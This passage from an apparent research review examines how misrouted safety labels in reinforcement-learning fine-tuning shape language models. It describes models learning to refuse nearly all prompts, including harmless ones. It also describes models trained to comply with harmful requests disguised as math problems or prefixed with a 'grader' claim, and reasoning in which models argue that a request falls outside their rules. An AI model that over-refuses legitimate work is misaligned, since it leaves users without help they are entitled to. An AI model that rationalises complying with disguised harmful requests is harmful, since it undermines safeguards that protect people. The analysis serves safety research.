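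*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how often an 8-billion-parameter model, before further training, refuses WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. The model refused in 17.5% of its sampled answers. With four answers to each prompt, 91% of the prompts got at least one answer that was not a refusal. That figure would have been 99.9% if every answer had the same 17.5% chance of being a refusal, regardless of the prompt. The model refused the other 9% or so of prompts all four times, and those prompts account for roughly half of its refusals.

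A wrong label changes little for prompts that the model always refuses. All eight responses in the group are refusals, so the judge scores them alike and the policy doesn't change. Even with the right label, the group would contain no useful answer for a helpfulness reward to reinforce. The label matters most for prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, because their groups can contain both kinds of response.

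Developers sometimes deliberately keep only prompts whose answers get mixed safety ratings. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety training run in which Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt, and the developers discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since such groups carry no signal. This filter would drop a misrouted question about souvenirs, because a guard model would rate all eight answers safe, but it would keep one about sleeping pills if the guard model flagged some of the answers. It would thus remove many of the label errors that teach the model nothing, but keep those that teach it to refuse.

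### Two training runs that ended in refusal

The same Qwen run shows how strongly a harm judge can favour refusal. In one version, the reward was 1 if the guard model rated both the reasoning and the answer "Safe", and 0 if it rated either "Unsafe" or "Controversial". A safe and helpful answer could get the same reward as a refusal, but the refusal rate on WildJailbreak test prompts still rose from 12.9% to 96.6% when the model answered without written reasoning, and from 6.5% to 95.2% when it reasoned first.

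The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. A second version of the reward scored answers for helpfulness and capped the score at −5 for any refusal and −10 for any unsafe answer. With this reward, the refusal rate without written reasoning fell to 5.3%.

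All the training prompts came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, so the run did not test misrouting, and most of the refusals it reinforced were probably reasonable. The run does show that a judge that favors neither refusals nor safe help can still produce a model that refuses nearly everything. This is probably because the judge almost never penalizes a refusal but sometimes penalizes a helpful answer on a sensitive topic.

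Mu and colleagues describe a more extreme case in the baseline model that learned from human ratings. Annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. For prompts labelled "comply", a refusal should have ranked low. But the instructions did not specify how many of these prompts should include a refusal among the four answers, and only a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals ranked high as ranked low.

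The first model trained with PPO against this reward model refused every "comply" prompt in the evaluation and had a perfect safety score. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. On "comply" prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers on average. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to every "comply" prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model trained on the repaired data refused about 15% of the "comply" prompts in the human evaluation, compared with about 2% for a model trained only for helpfulness.

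This experiment did not test misrouting either, since the fault lay in the comparisons under the "comply" label, and Mu and colleagues do not trace it to prompts with the wrong label. They also used PPO, so the calculations for GRPO groups do not carry over directly. But as with a harm judge on a misrouted prompt, the reward barely separated a refusal from a useful answer to a harmless question. Nothing on those prompts discouraged refusal, so refusals learned on harmful prompts could carry over to them. A reward that merely fails to penalize refusals may therefore be dangerous in a run that also rewards refusal elsewhere.

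Yuan and colleagues avoid the tie by making the reward depend on safety and helpfulness together for every safety-related prompt. An apology that offers nothing scores low even though it is safe. A full answer to a harmless question about sleeping pills could score highest, provided its safety score was high.

### When the label switches the behaviour directly

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a module halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. The module classifies each prompt and sets a "safety bit" to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The later layers use the bit to determine whether the model helps or refuses, so the label controls the answer directly, with no reward in between.

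They trained the classifier on 18,000 ordinary instructions labelled safe and 18,000 prompts labelled unsafe, each of which had drawn at least one unsafe response from a model. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the same sources. They then tested the whole model on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
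|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit forced to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit forced to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |

The model answered 238 of the 250 safe prompts when the bit was forced to "safe", but only 82 when the classifier set it. Since the model refused everything when the bit was set to "unsafe", the classifier must have mislabelled between 156 and 168 of the safe prompts, or about two-thirds. Feng and colleagues give the question about killing a Python process as one example, and they suspect that their narrow training data caused the errors. Ordinary instructions seldom contain alarming words, so the classifier had little chance to learn that such words can be harmless.

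The experiment used supervised training with no reward, and the wrong labels affected the model only when it answered prompts after training. It therefore doesn't measure how much refusal a misrouted prompt would teach a policy. It does isolate the effect of the label, because both settings used the same weights and prompts and differed only in the label. It also shows that a classifier can be almost perfect on prompts like those it was trained on and still fail on most borderline ones.

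The training data for the later layers are more relevant to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues took 9,000 ordinary requests and paired each with both a helpful answer and a refusal. With the bit at 0, the model learned to say it could not assist with a question about data visualization tools. Training on thousands of refusals of harmless requests barely harmed its behaviour with the bit at 1, when it answered as many safe XSTest prompts as the original model. The bit explained each refusal, so the model didn't need to connect refusing to the request. A policy trained with a routed reward normally doesn't see the prompt label, so if a misrouted prompt teaches it to refuse, it can connect the refusal only to the prompt itself.

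## What does a model learn from a harmful request scored only for helpfulness?

Suppose a user asks how to break into someone else's email account and presents the request as a scene in a novel. If the classifier labels the prompt harmless, a helpfulness reward scores the eight sampled answers, and no safety judge evaluates them.

Scoring a harmful request only for helpfulness has a less predictable effect than sending a harmless question to a safety judge. Developers build safety judges to score refusals highly, so their effect on a misrouted prompt is fairly predictable. Helpfulness rewards aren't built to rank refusals of harmful requests, so a refusal may score above or below compliance. The prompts differ too, because the harmful requests that a classifier misses tend to be disguised.

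### How a helpfulness reward ranks refusals

Mu and colleagues describe a reward model trained on comparisons in which annotators ranked answers only by how much they helped the user. The data contained no requests for unsafe content, so the model had no examples from which to learn whether refusing a harmful request is better than answering it. Its scores for responses to harmful requests are extrapolated from ordinary requests.

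This explains why, on the prompts that called for a hard refusal, the helpfulness score did not distinguish a perfect refusal from disallowed content. Mu and colleagues also tried their rules on reward models that were overcautious and on some that sometimes preferred unsafe answers, and the rules improved safety behaviour with both.

In the TARS ablation, GRM did about as well as the moderation rating at scoring harmful prompts. A general preference model therefore does not always favour the harmful answer, perhaps because some of its training data included harmful requests.

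SARA's score for benign prompts depends only on how strongly the answer refuses. If a harmful request is mislabelled as benign, a full refusal scores 0 and full compliance scores 1. All fully compliant answers tie, so this reward teaches the model to comply without favouring the most harmful answers.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) uses a graded reward. A judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 5, one for how much of the request it covers and one for how usable it is. The judge is instructed to disregard whether the request should have been answered. The reward is the sum of the two scores divided by 10. A plain refusal gets about 0.1 and a complete answer gets 1.

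Suppose the policy refuses the email request six times, gives one vague overview and writes one full set of instructions. The refusals each get a reward of 0.1, the overview might get 0.4, and the instructions get 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of −0.5, the overview +0.5 and the instructions +2.5.

If the policy instead refuses seven times and gives only the overview, the overview gets +2.65. The policy can therefore move towards harmful detail in steps, without sampling a fully harmful answer at the start. It may also stop at a harmless overview if it never samples anything more useful. When all eight answers comply, the reward still ranks them, with the most complete one highest. By contrast, a harm judge mistakenly given a harmless prompt often gives every answer the same score.

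### Why the missed prompts are the disguised ones

Because guard models do worst on disguised requests, the prompts they miss are not a random sample of the harmful ones.

Suppose a pool contains 1,800 plainly harmful prompts and 200 disguised ones, and a classifier catches 98% of the plain prompts and half of the disguised ones. It misses 36 plain prompts and 100 disguised ones. Disguised prompts therefore make up 10% of the harmful prompts but 74% of those scored only for helpfulness. The classifier's overall recall of 93% does not show this concentration.

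Training then rewards the policy for refusing plainly worded harmful requests and for answering many of the disguised ones. The policy's input includes the wording that determined the label but not the label itself, so the policy can learn to refuse harmful requests that look harmful and answer those that don't. The result is a safety gap, a kind of harmful request that the model answers even though it refuses similar ones.

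The model should learn to comply most strongly with harmful requests whose disguise the classifier always misses. If the classifier catches half the prompts of some kind, training rewards compliance on some and penalizes it on similar ones, so the effects partly cancel. This reasoning is based on how classifiers perform in tests, and a developer could check it by reading the missed prompts in a real training pool.

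### An experiment that built the pattern on purpose

Khursheed and colleagues used GRPO to train OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on 1,034 requests. These included harmful requests from HarmBench, borderline ones from OR-Bench's hard set, and ordinary chat. Each request appeared once as written and once rewritten as a math problem.

For a harmful request as written, the reward was the negative of the helpfulness score, so the model lost reward by answering. For the mathematical version of the same request, and for all borderline and chat requests, the reward was the helpfulness score itself. A reward routed by a prompt classifier would have much the same effect if the classifier caught every plain harmful request and missed every mathematical one.

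To test the result, they sampled three answers to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that were not used in training. A second judge rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a request as answered harmfully if its three ratings averaged at least 3.

Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and 8.1% of the mathematical ones. The share for mathematical requests rose to 82% after 60 training steps and 92% after 120.

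Compliance also rose somewhat on requests recast as programming tasks, which never appeared in training. It barely rose on requests recast as a scene in a story, on requests that opened with the word "Hypothetically", or on the plain versions. Rewarding compliance with one disguise therefore weakened refusals mainly for that disguise.

The model probably stayed safe on plain harmful requests because every training step also penalised answering them. A second experiment supports this reading. Khursheed and colleagues replaced the mathematical form with an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the people who score the model, and trained gpt-oss-20b in a single run of 150 steps. By the end, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the opener and under 1% without it. Partway through, it had also answered up to a third of the requests without the opener, but further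 training with the penalty reversed this.

They also applied the opposing reward to models with more safety training. They had first taught these versions of gpt-oss-20b a written constitution of five rules, including one to avoid harm. In some runs, a judge then scored how well the models followed the constitution on all prompts except the harmful mathematical ones. The table shows the share of mathematical requests that each group of models answered harmfully.

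| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness, with a penalty for answering plain harmful requests | 8.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Constitution judge | 8.1% | 67% | not run |
| Constitution-trained | Helpfulness, with a penalty for answering plain harmful requests | at most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
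| Constitution-trained | Constitution judge | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The last row suggests that good labels on most prompts may not make up for bad labels on the rest. These models started with the lowest rates of harmful answers, and a safety judge scored three-quarters of their training prompts, but after 120 steps they still gave harmful answers to more than half the mathematical requests. These results come from one run for each model and starting point.

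Khursheed and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before their harmful answers. After 120 steps, the constitution-trained models described the request as harmful, or considered whether to answer it, before about 86% of these answers, compared with 24% for the original model. In 92% of cases, their reasoning contained an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a shiv (an improvised knife) is only a small weapon. The original model wrote such an argument before 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

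A false negative can affect a policy in two ways. The policy can fail to connect the disguised request with harm, or it can make the connection and learn an excuse for complying. The second might be easier to catch, because a monitor can look for the excuse in the written reasoning.

### How far the experiment resembles a labelling error

Harmful requests in mathematical form made up 16 of the 64 prompts in each step, or 25%, a far larger share than ordinary classifier errors would produce. In the earlier worked example, only about one in a thousand prompts in the harmless group was harmful. The experiment therefore shows what a policy learns from many consistent errors. How quickly a policy would learn the same thing from a few scattered errors is unknown.

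The judge also had more information than a helpfulness reward model normally would, because it always received the plain request, even when the model being tested received only the mathematical version. It therefore scored answers on how well they served the hidden purpose. A normal reward model would score them against the disguised wording, and might give a high score to an abstract mathematical answer that helps nobody do harm. This difference should matter less for disguises that leave the purpose easy to see, such as a thin fictional frame.

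Finally, all the runs used one model of one size, and Claude models did much of the judging. Khursheed and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with other judges and report that the findings held.

### Does a safe model ever sample the harmful answer?

A well-trained model is less exposed to false negatives but not immune, because the reward can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy samples one. If a policy gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples, the same calculation used earlier for refusals gives a 2.4% chance that the 24 responses TARS would draw for a prompt include one. If it does so 8% of the time, the chance is 86%.

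Misrouted prompts are probably closer to the second case, because a disguise that gets past a classifier often works on the policy too. *Safety Mid-Training* reports that Qwen3-4B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 10.7% of harmful prompts from AdvBench, which states requests directly, and 76.3% of those from WildJailbreak, which disguises them. Safety training cut these attack success rates to 1.0% and 20.0%, even though WildJailbreak had supplied some of the training prompts.

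The evaluation used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step. The harmful answer was therefore roughly the model's default on the remaining 20% of WildJailbreak prompts, and eight random samples would very probably include it. If a classifier also misses these prompts, training would have many harmful answers to reinforce. A policy much more capable than the classifier would be safer, since it could recognise disguises that the classifier misses. These figures don't measure how often the policy and the classifier fail on the same prompts.

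Experiments by Khursheed and colleagues show that a low starting rate gives limited protection. Their constitution-trained models rose from at most 1.4% to 51–71% in 60 steps. In the experiment with the opening paragraph, gpt-oss-20b started at zero with and without it, and still reached 96%.

The model may have produced some harmful answers despite its starting rate of zero. One answer with the top harm rating of 5 and two refusals rated 1 average 2.3, below the threshold of 3, so the measure misses a request that the model answers harmfully one time in three. The training prompts also came from a different dataset, and the judge's partial credit could have shifted the policy from vague answers to detailed ones.

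The number of samples matters as much as the starting rate of harmful answers. In the experiment with math problems, the policy wrote 256 answers per step to misrouted harmful prompts, or 15,360 over 60 steps. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the reward would have about 15 to reinforce even if the rate never rose. With 100 misrouted prompts, eight answers to each and three passes through the data, the policy would write 2,400 answers, two or three of them harmful. A small run with a single misrouted prompt would most likely produce none.

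A rare harmful answer, like a lone refusal, gets a large advantage once it appears (about +3.9 in a group of 16), and learning speeds up as such answers become more common. A model that starts out safe is therefore probably somewhat protected against a few false negatives, but much less so if they keep occurring.

### When every label is right

Helpfulness rewards can also affect safety even when no prompts are misrouted. *Safety Mid-Training* compared two GRPO runs of 5,000 prompts each, with eight answers per prompt. One run mixed safety prompts with general ones. The other used only general prompts, and a judge scored the answers for task performance with no safety term.

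For the Qwen3-4B base model, the general-only run ended 13.2 points lower on safety than the mixed run. For the version that had received the paper's safety mid-training (an extra stage of training before instruction tuning), the gap was 1.4 points. General ability scores changed little in either case. Because the comparison uses the final scores of two runs, some of the 13.2-point gap may be safety that the mixed run gained rather than safety that the general-only run lost.

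This result is a baseline for false negatives. Rewarding a safe model for ordinary helpfulness left its refusals almost intact. But the general-only run contained no harmful prompts, so it doesn't show what happens when a few are included and the model earns reward for answering them.

Harmless prompts that a model tends to refuse are riskier to train on. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary instructions so that a safety-trained model would often refuse them, and paired each one with its original harmless answer. A guard model flagged none of the pairs. The team fine-tuned three models on these pairs for 300 steps and tested them on harmful requests. A judge rated the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table shows the average rating on AdvBench.

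| Model | Trained on ordinary harmless data | Trained on harmless prompts rewritten to draw refusals | Trained on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Training a model to answer harmless prompts it would have refused made it more willing to answer harmful ones, though it remained much safer than a model trained on harmful answers. Its refusal rate on ordinary instructions barely changed, from 3.0% before training to 3.5% after, so the effect was specific to safety.

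Harm ratings after training were higher when the model had initially refused more of the training instructions. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 instructions and kept the answers the same. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training, the average harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Each average comes from a single run.

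High initial refusal was not enough to make the trained model comply with harmful requests. In both versions of a smaller test, the same alarming words made the model refuse more than 90% of the harmless prompts before training. After training, the model answered 5% of harmful requests without refusing if the words had stood in a predictable place, and 69% if their place had varied. Wang and colleagues infer that when the place was predictable, the model learned to discount words in that position and kept its general habit of refusing.

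This finding fits the narrow results of the math-problem experiment. When harmful prompts all use the same disguise, the policy can learn to comply only when it sees that disguise. Missed prompts that hide their harm in many different ways would have no such feature in common, so compliance might spread further. Neither group of researchers tested that prediction with reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies a given answer and never has to sample one. A helpfulness reward could have a similar effect more slowly. If a policy refuses each harmless prompt 88% of the time, 64% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one that answers the prompt, and a reward that favours answers would reinforce it.

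Their training set also contained no harmful requests paired with refusals. TARS did train on harmful prompts with a safety reward, which may explain why its borderline prompts did not weaken safety. The proportions also differed. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten prompts in a set of 1,000 examples, most of the damage appeared above 70%. In TARS, borderline prompts made up less than half of the training prompts.

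In a control run, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the mathematical versions of the harmful requests with harmless prompts, but kept both the penalty on plain harmful requests and the reward for answering harmless math problems. The constitution-trained models then gave harmful answers to about 8% of the mathematical harmful requests in the test, up from at most 1.4%. Rewarding correct answers to harmless prompts in the same style reduced safety somewhat, but the rate rose to between 51% and 71% only when the harmful requests themselves earned the helpfulness reward.

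## How far does the lesson spread beyond the mislabelled prompts?

A language model answers every prompt with the same weights, so training it on one prompt also changes how it answers others. The change is largest for prompts that the model represents similarly. Safety training depends on this spread, called generalisation, because a model trained to refuse a few thousand harmful requests must also refuse ones it has never seen. The effect of a wrong label can spread in the same way. If the question about sleeping pills goes to a refusal judge, the model may also start refusing questions about painkillers, even if the classifier labelled all of those correctly.

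### Which prompts share an update

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measure how strongly a training step on one prompt should move the model's answer to another. They use gradients, which describe how much each weight affects an output. If the outputs for two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, a step that changes one will also change the other. Let z(x) be the scores that the model gives to every possible first token (word or part of a word) of its answer to prompt x, and ∇z(x) their gradient. The similarity of a training prompt x to another prompt x′ is:

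$$s(x',x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla z(x')\,\nabla z(x)^{\top} \rVert_F}{\lVert \nabla z(x')\,\nabla z(x')^{\top} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A prompt's similarity to itself is 1. Lu and colleagues look only at the first token because earlier research found that it largely determines whether a model refuses.

One study fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on borderline prompts also rose above 20%. Throughout training, the similarity between harmful and borderline prompts from XSTest stayed high and barely changed, and the refusal rates for the two groups rose together.

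Lu and colleagues then tried to break the link by adding a stage of contrastive training before the same fine-tuning, to push the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart. This reduced the similarity between the two groups. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the borderline prompts instead of 34%, and Llama-3-8B answered 85% instead of 59%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two points. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone, because refusals fell when the similarity did. But the extra stage also changed other things, and it lowered scores on some knowledge tests.

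These refusals came from training on 1,000 harmful prompts. A misrouted prompt is harmless, so it probably resembles borderline prompts more closely than a harmful prompt does. Refusals learned on it should therefore spread to those borderline prompts at least as easily. Lu and colleagues did not test this, since they used supervised training and correct labels.

### Harmless phrases that come to trigger refusals

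Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. When someone asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, the mentions of a cabinet, documents and an office are harmless, and so is asking for an explanation. A model trained to refuse the request can learn to associate any of these parts with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these cues refusal triggers.

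To find them, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. The filing cabinet request became a question about how to open a cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rephrased each harmless version in three ways, each further from the original, first changing only the wording, then dropping one element, then dropping any number of elements. The table shows refusal rates on these harmless prompts before and after supervised safety training, for a version of Llama-3 that refused few prompts to begin with.

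| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained with all the weight on harmful prompts | Trained with 20% of the weight on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals fell as the prompts moved further from the harmful originals, but even the loosest versions were refused almost half the time in the last column. A separate test on ordinary chat prompts fit the same pattern. The prompts that a safety-trained model refused were closer to the refusal triggers in its internal representations than the prompts it answered.

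Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama-3 model with reinforcement learning, using PPO and a rule-based reward that checks whether an answer is harmful. In both training runs, the harmless data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The next table compares refusal rates on five sets of harmless prompts.

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
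|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general chat) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

With reinforcement learning, the model rarely refused chat, maths and database questions, but it refused nearly every hard prompt from OR-Bench. An evaluation that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. The comparison covers only one model. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a useful answer that opened with an apology would count as a refusal.

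Replacing Alpaca with harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers reduced the spread. After reinforcement learning with this data, the model refused 57.1% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and 18% of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. It also became less safe, as the share of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that it did not refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

### What harmless look-alikes contribute

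*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* measured the same trade-off with harmless prompts in jailbreak form, which use the role-play and hypothetical framings common in jailbreaks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts. The supervised training set kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In the runs reported below, the model trained on half of these prompts, either the hardest half or a random half. Other runs alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, paired with useful answers.

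| Training data | Attack success rate on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts in jailbreak form | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Harmful prompts and harmless ones in jailbreak form | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

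The ranges cover two test sets of jailbreak-form prompts and the two ways of choosing the harmful half. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse about four in five harmless prompts that shared their form. Adding the harmless prompts undid much of this but raised the attack success rate by three to five points. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with higher refusal rates, which fell from 90–94% to 52–72%.

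No label was deliberately wrong in this experiment, so it measures how far correct refusals spread. It also suggests why mislabelling harmless prompts in jailbreak form would be damaging. These prompts counteract the spread only if training rewards useful answers to them, and a classifier is likely to label them harmful.

### How many wrong labels tip a cluster

Consider a cluster of harmless prompts that the model treats alike, such as questions about the overdose risk of common medicines. Suppose the classifier misroutes a share e of them to a refusal judge. On the correctly routed prompts, answering earns g more than refusing. On the misrouted ones, answering earns l less. Averaged over the cluster, answering still pays as long as

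$$(1-e)\,g > e\,l, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If the helpfulness reward scores a useful answer 0.4 higher than a refusal, and the refusal judge scores it 1 lower, answering and refusing break even when 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of a cluster's prompts are misrouted to the refusal judge. Above that rate, the model gets a higher average reward by refusing the whole cluster, including the prompts with correct labels.

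The break-even rate varies widely with the two rewards:

| Rewards | Gain from answering when routed correctly | Loss from answering when misrouted | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.4 | 1 | 29% |
| Stronger helpfulness reward, refusal judge | 0.6 | 1 | 38% |
| Stronger helpfulness reward, harm judge that rates the answers 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Helpfulness reward that barely separates answers from refusals | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
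| Harm judge that scores answers and refusals alike | any | 0 | none |

These rates apply when training uses the rewards as they are or only subtracts the group average. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and when each group contains only two different scores, the size of the gap cancels out, as it did in the calculation for a single prompt. For a given mix of refusals and answers, a misrouted group then gets exactly the opposite advantages from a correctly routed one. If A is the set of advantages under the correct label, the average over the cluster is:

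$$(1-e)\,A + e\,(-A) = (1-2e)\,A$$

This is positive below e = 1/2 and negative above it, so the break-even rate becomes one half for any g and l. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same expression for a checker that sometimes reverses the scores of a whole group. They point out that the expression applies before clipping, a common step that limits the size of each update.

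Real helpfulness scores vary between answers, which lowers the break-even rate somewhat. Suppose six answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two refusals score 0.2. Part of the standard deviation now comes from differences among the answers, so each refusal gets −1.38 instead of −1.73. If a refusal judge gives the misrouted groups only two distinct scores, the break-even rate falls from 50% to about 44%.

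The same reasoning applies to false negatives. In a cluster of harmful prompts with the same disguise, refusing earns more reward on average than complying as long as the share labelled harmless is below l/(g+l), or 71% with the values 0.4 and 1. Dividing by the spread lowers this threshold to 50%, so with these rewards it makes a model more tolerant of false positives and less tolerant of false negatives.

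All of this assumes that the model can't tell which prompts in the cluster are misrouted. If the wrong labels follow a visible feature, such as the mathematical form in the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the model can learn one behaviour for prompts with the feature and another for the rest. The derivation also leaves out harmful prompts that the model confuses with the harmless ones, and Lu and colleagues' similarity scores suggest that this is common. If 40% of a cluster is harmful and correctly labelled, misrouting one in six of the harmless prompts is enough for training to reward refusal on half of the cluster.

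Errors below the break-even rate still slow learning. At e = 30%, the average advantage is 40% of what it would be with correct labels. A short training run may end before the model has unlearned the refusals it started with.

### A low average can hide a bad cluster

If a classifier mislabels 300 of 10,000 harmless prompts (3%) at random, a cluster of ten similar prompts has about a five-in-a-million chance of containing five or more wrong labels. The chance that at least half the labels are wrong is even smaller in larger clusters. Nearly every cluster would therefore stay far below the break-even rate, and the errors would mostly slow learning.

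Now suppose that 400 of the prompts concern medicines and that the classifier mislabels 240 of them because they mention overdoses. The other 60 errors fall among the remaining 9,600 prompts. The overall error rate is still 3%, but 60% of the questions about medicines have the wrong label, which is above the break-even rate of one half. Training would reward refusing these questions, and the model could also start refusing similar questions outside the cluster.

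Classifiers are much more likely to make errors of the second kind. They apply the same learned rule to every prompt, so a classifier that mislabels one prompt will often mislabel similar ones too. The classifier in *Safe Transformer*, for example, misclassified most of the safe prompts in XSTest. Running the same classifier again wouldn't help, because it would repeat most of its mistakes.

### Evidence from noisy rewards in maths and code

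Researchers have studied wrong rewards in detail for maths and programming, where they can check answers against a known solution. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic and deliberately introduced errors into the reward. Random errors mostly delayed learning, with little effect on the final result. Other errors depended on what the answer contained. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned full reward, accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker had accepted few wrong answers at the start of training, so its initial error rate did not predict this failure.

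"Certainly" did less damage because a model could add it to a correct solution, whereas the code-like "python" text replaced the calculation. A refusal is closer to the "python" case, since it replaces the useful answer. But the trigger in the arithmetic experiment earned a reward on every problem, while a refusal earns one only when the prompt is misrouted and loses reward when the prompt is routed correctly. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the model did not exploit a trigger in the same experiment when it worked only half the time. That fits the idea of a break-even rate, though the trigger was in the answer, not the prompt.

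Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and repeat a response that exploits them. They find that systematic errors tied to particular inputs, which the model cannot trigger, either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. Misrouting is mostly this kind of error, because a policy doesn't choose its prompts and cannot cause more of them to be misrouted. It is therefore likely to damage some clusters and their neighbours without causing the complete collapse seen in the "python" experiment.

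The closest match to a wrong prompt label is an error that reverses the scores of a whole group of answers. Plesner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on short programming problems. Reversing the scores for up to 20% of groups kept average performance within one percentage point of training with correct scores. Performance was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups did less harm than corrupting individual answers. However, they chose the reversed groups afresh each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong prompt label stays the same in every pass through the data. The experiment also had no lasting clusters of errors.

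Tolerance for errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test with 40% of the questions affected, against 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were affected.

Results are more mixed when the errors are wrong reference answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistake and found that performance in most settings stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a 50% error rate and found a clear loss in performance on all three benchmarks. Five newer algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, did no better than GRPO. The difference in error rates explains some of the disagreement,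 but the models and tasks also differed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adjusts training for known error rates. With 10% of wrong answers accepted and 20% of correct ones rejected at random, the adjusted runs beat the unadjusted one and came close to training with correct rewards. This adjustment assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. If a prompt classifier's mistakes were concentrated in a few topics, the adjustment would overcorrect most topics and undercorrect the worst ones.

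### A safety run with imperfect labels

Mu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety training. Their rule-based runs used the moderation model's labels, even though human annotators disagreed with about 12% of them. In the human evaluation, researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
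| Trained for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Trained on human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Trained with rule-based rewards and automatic labels | 97.3% | 97.0% |

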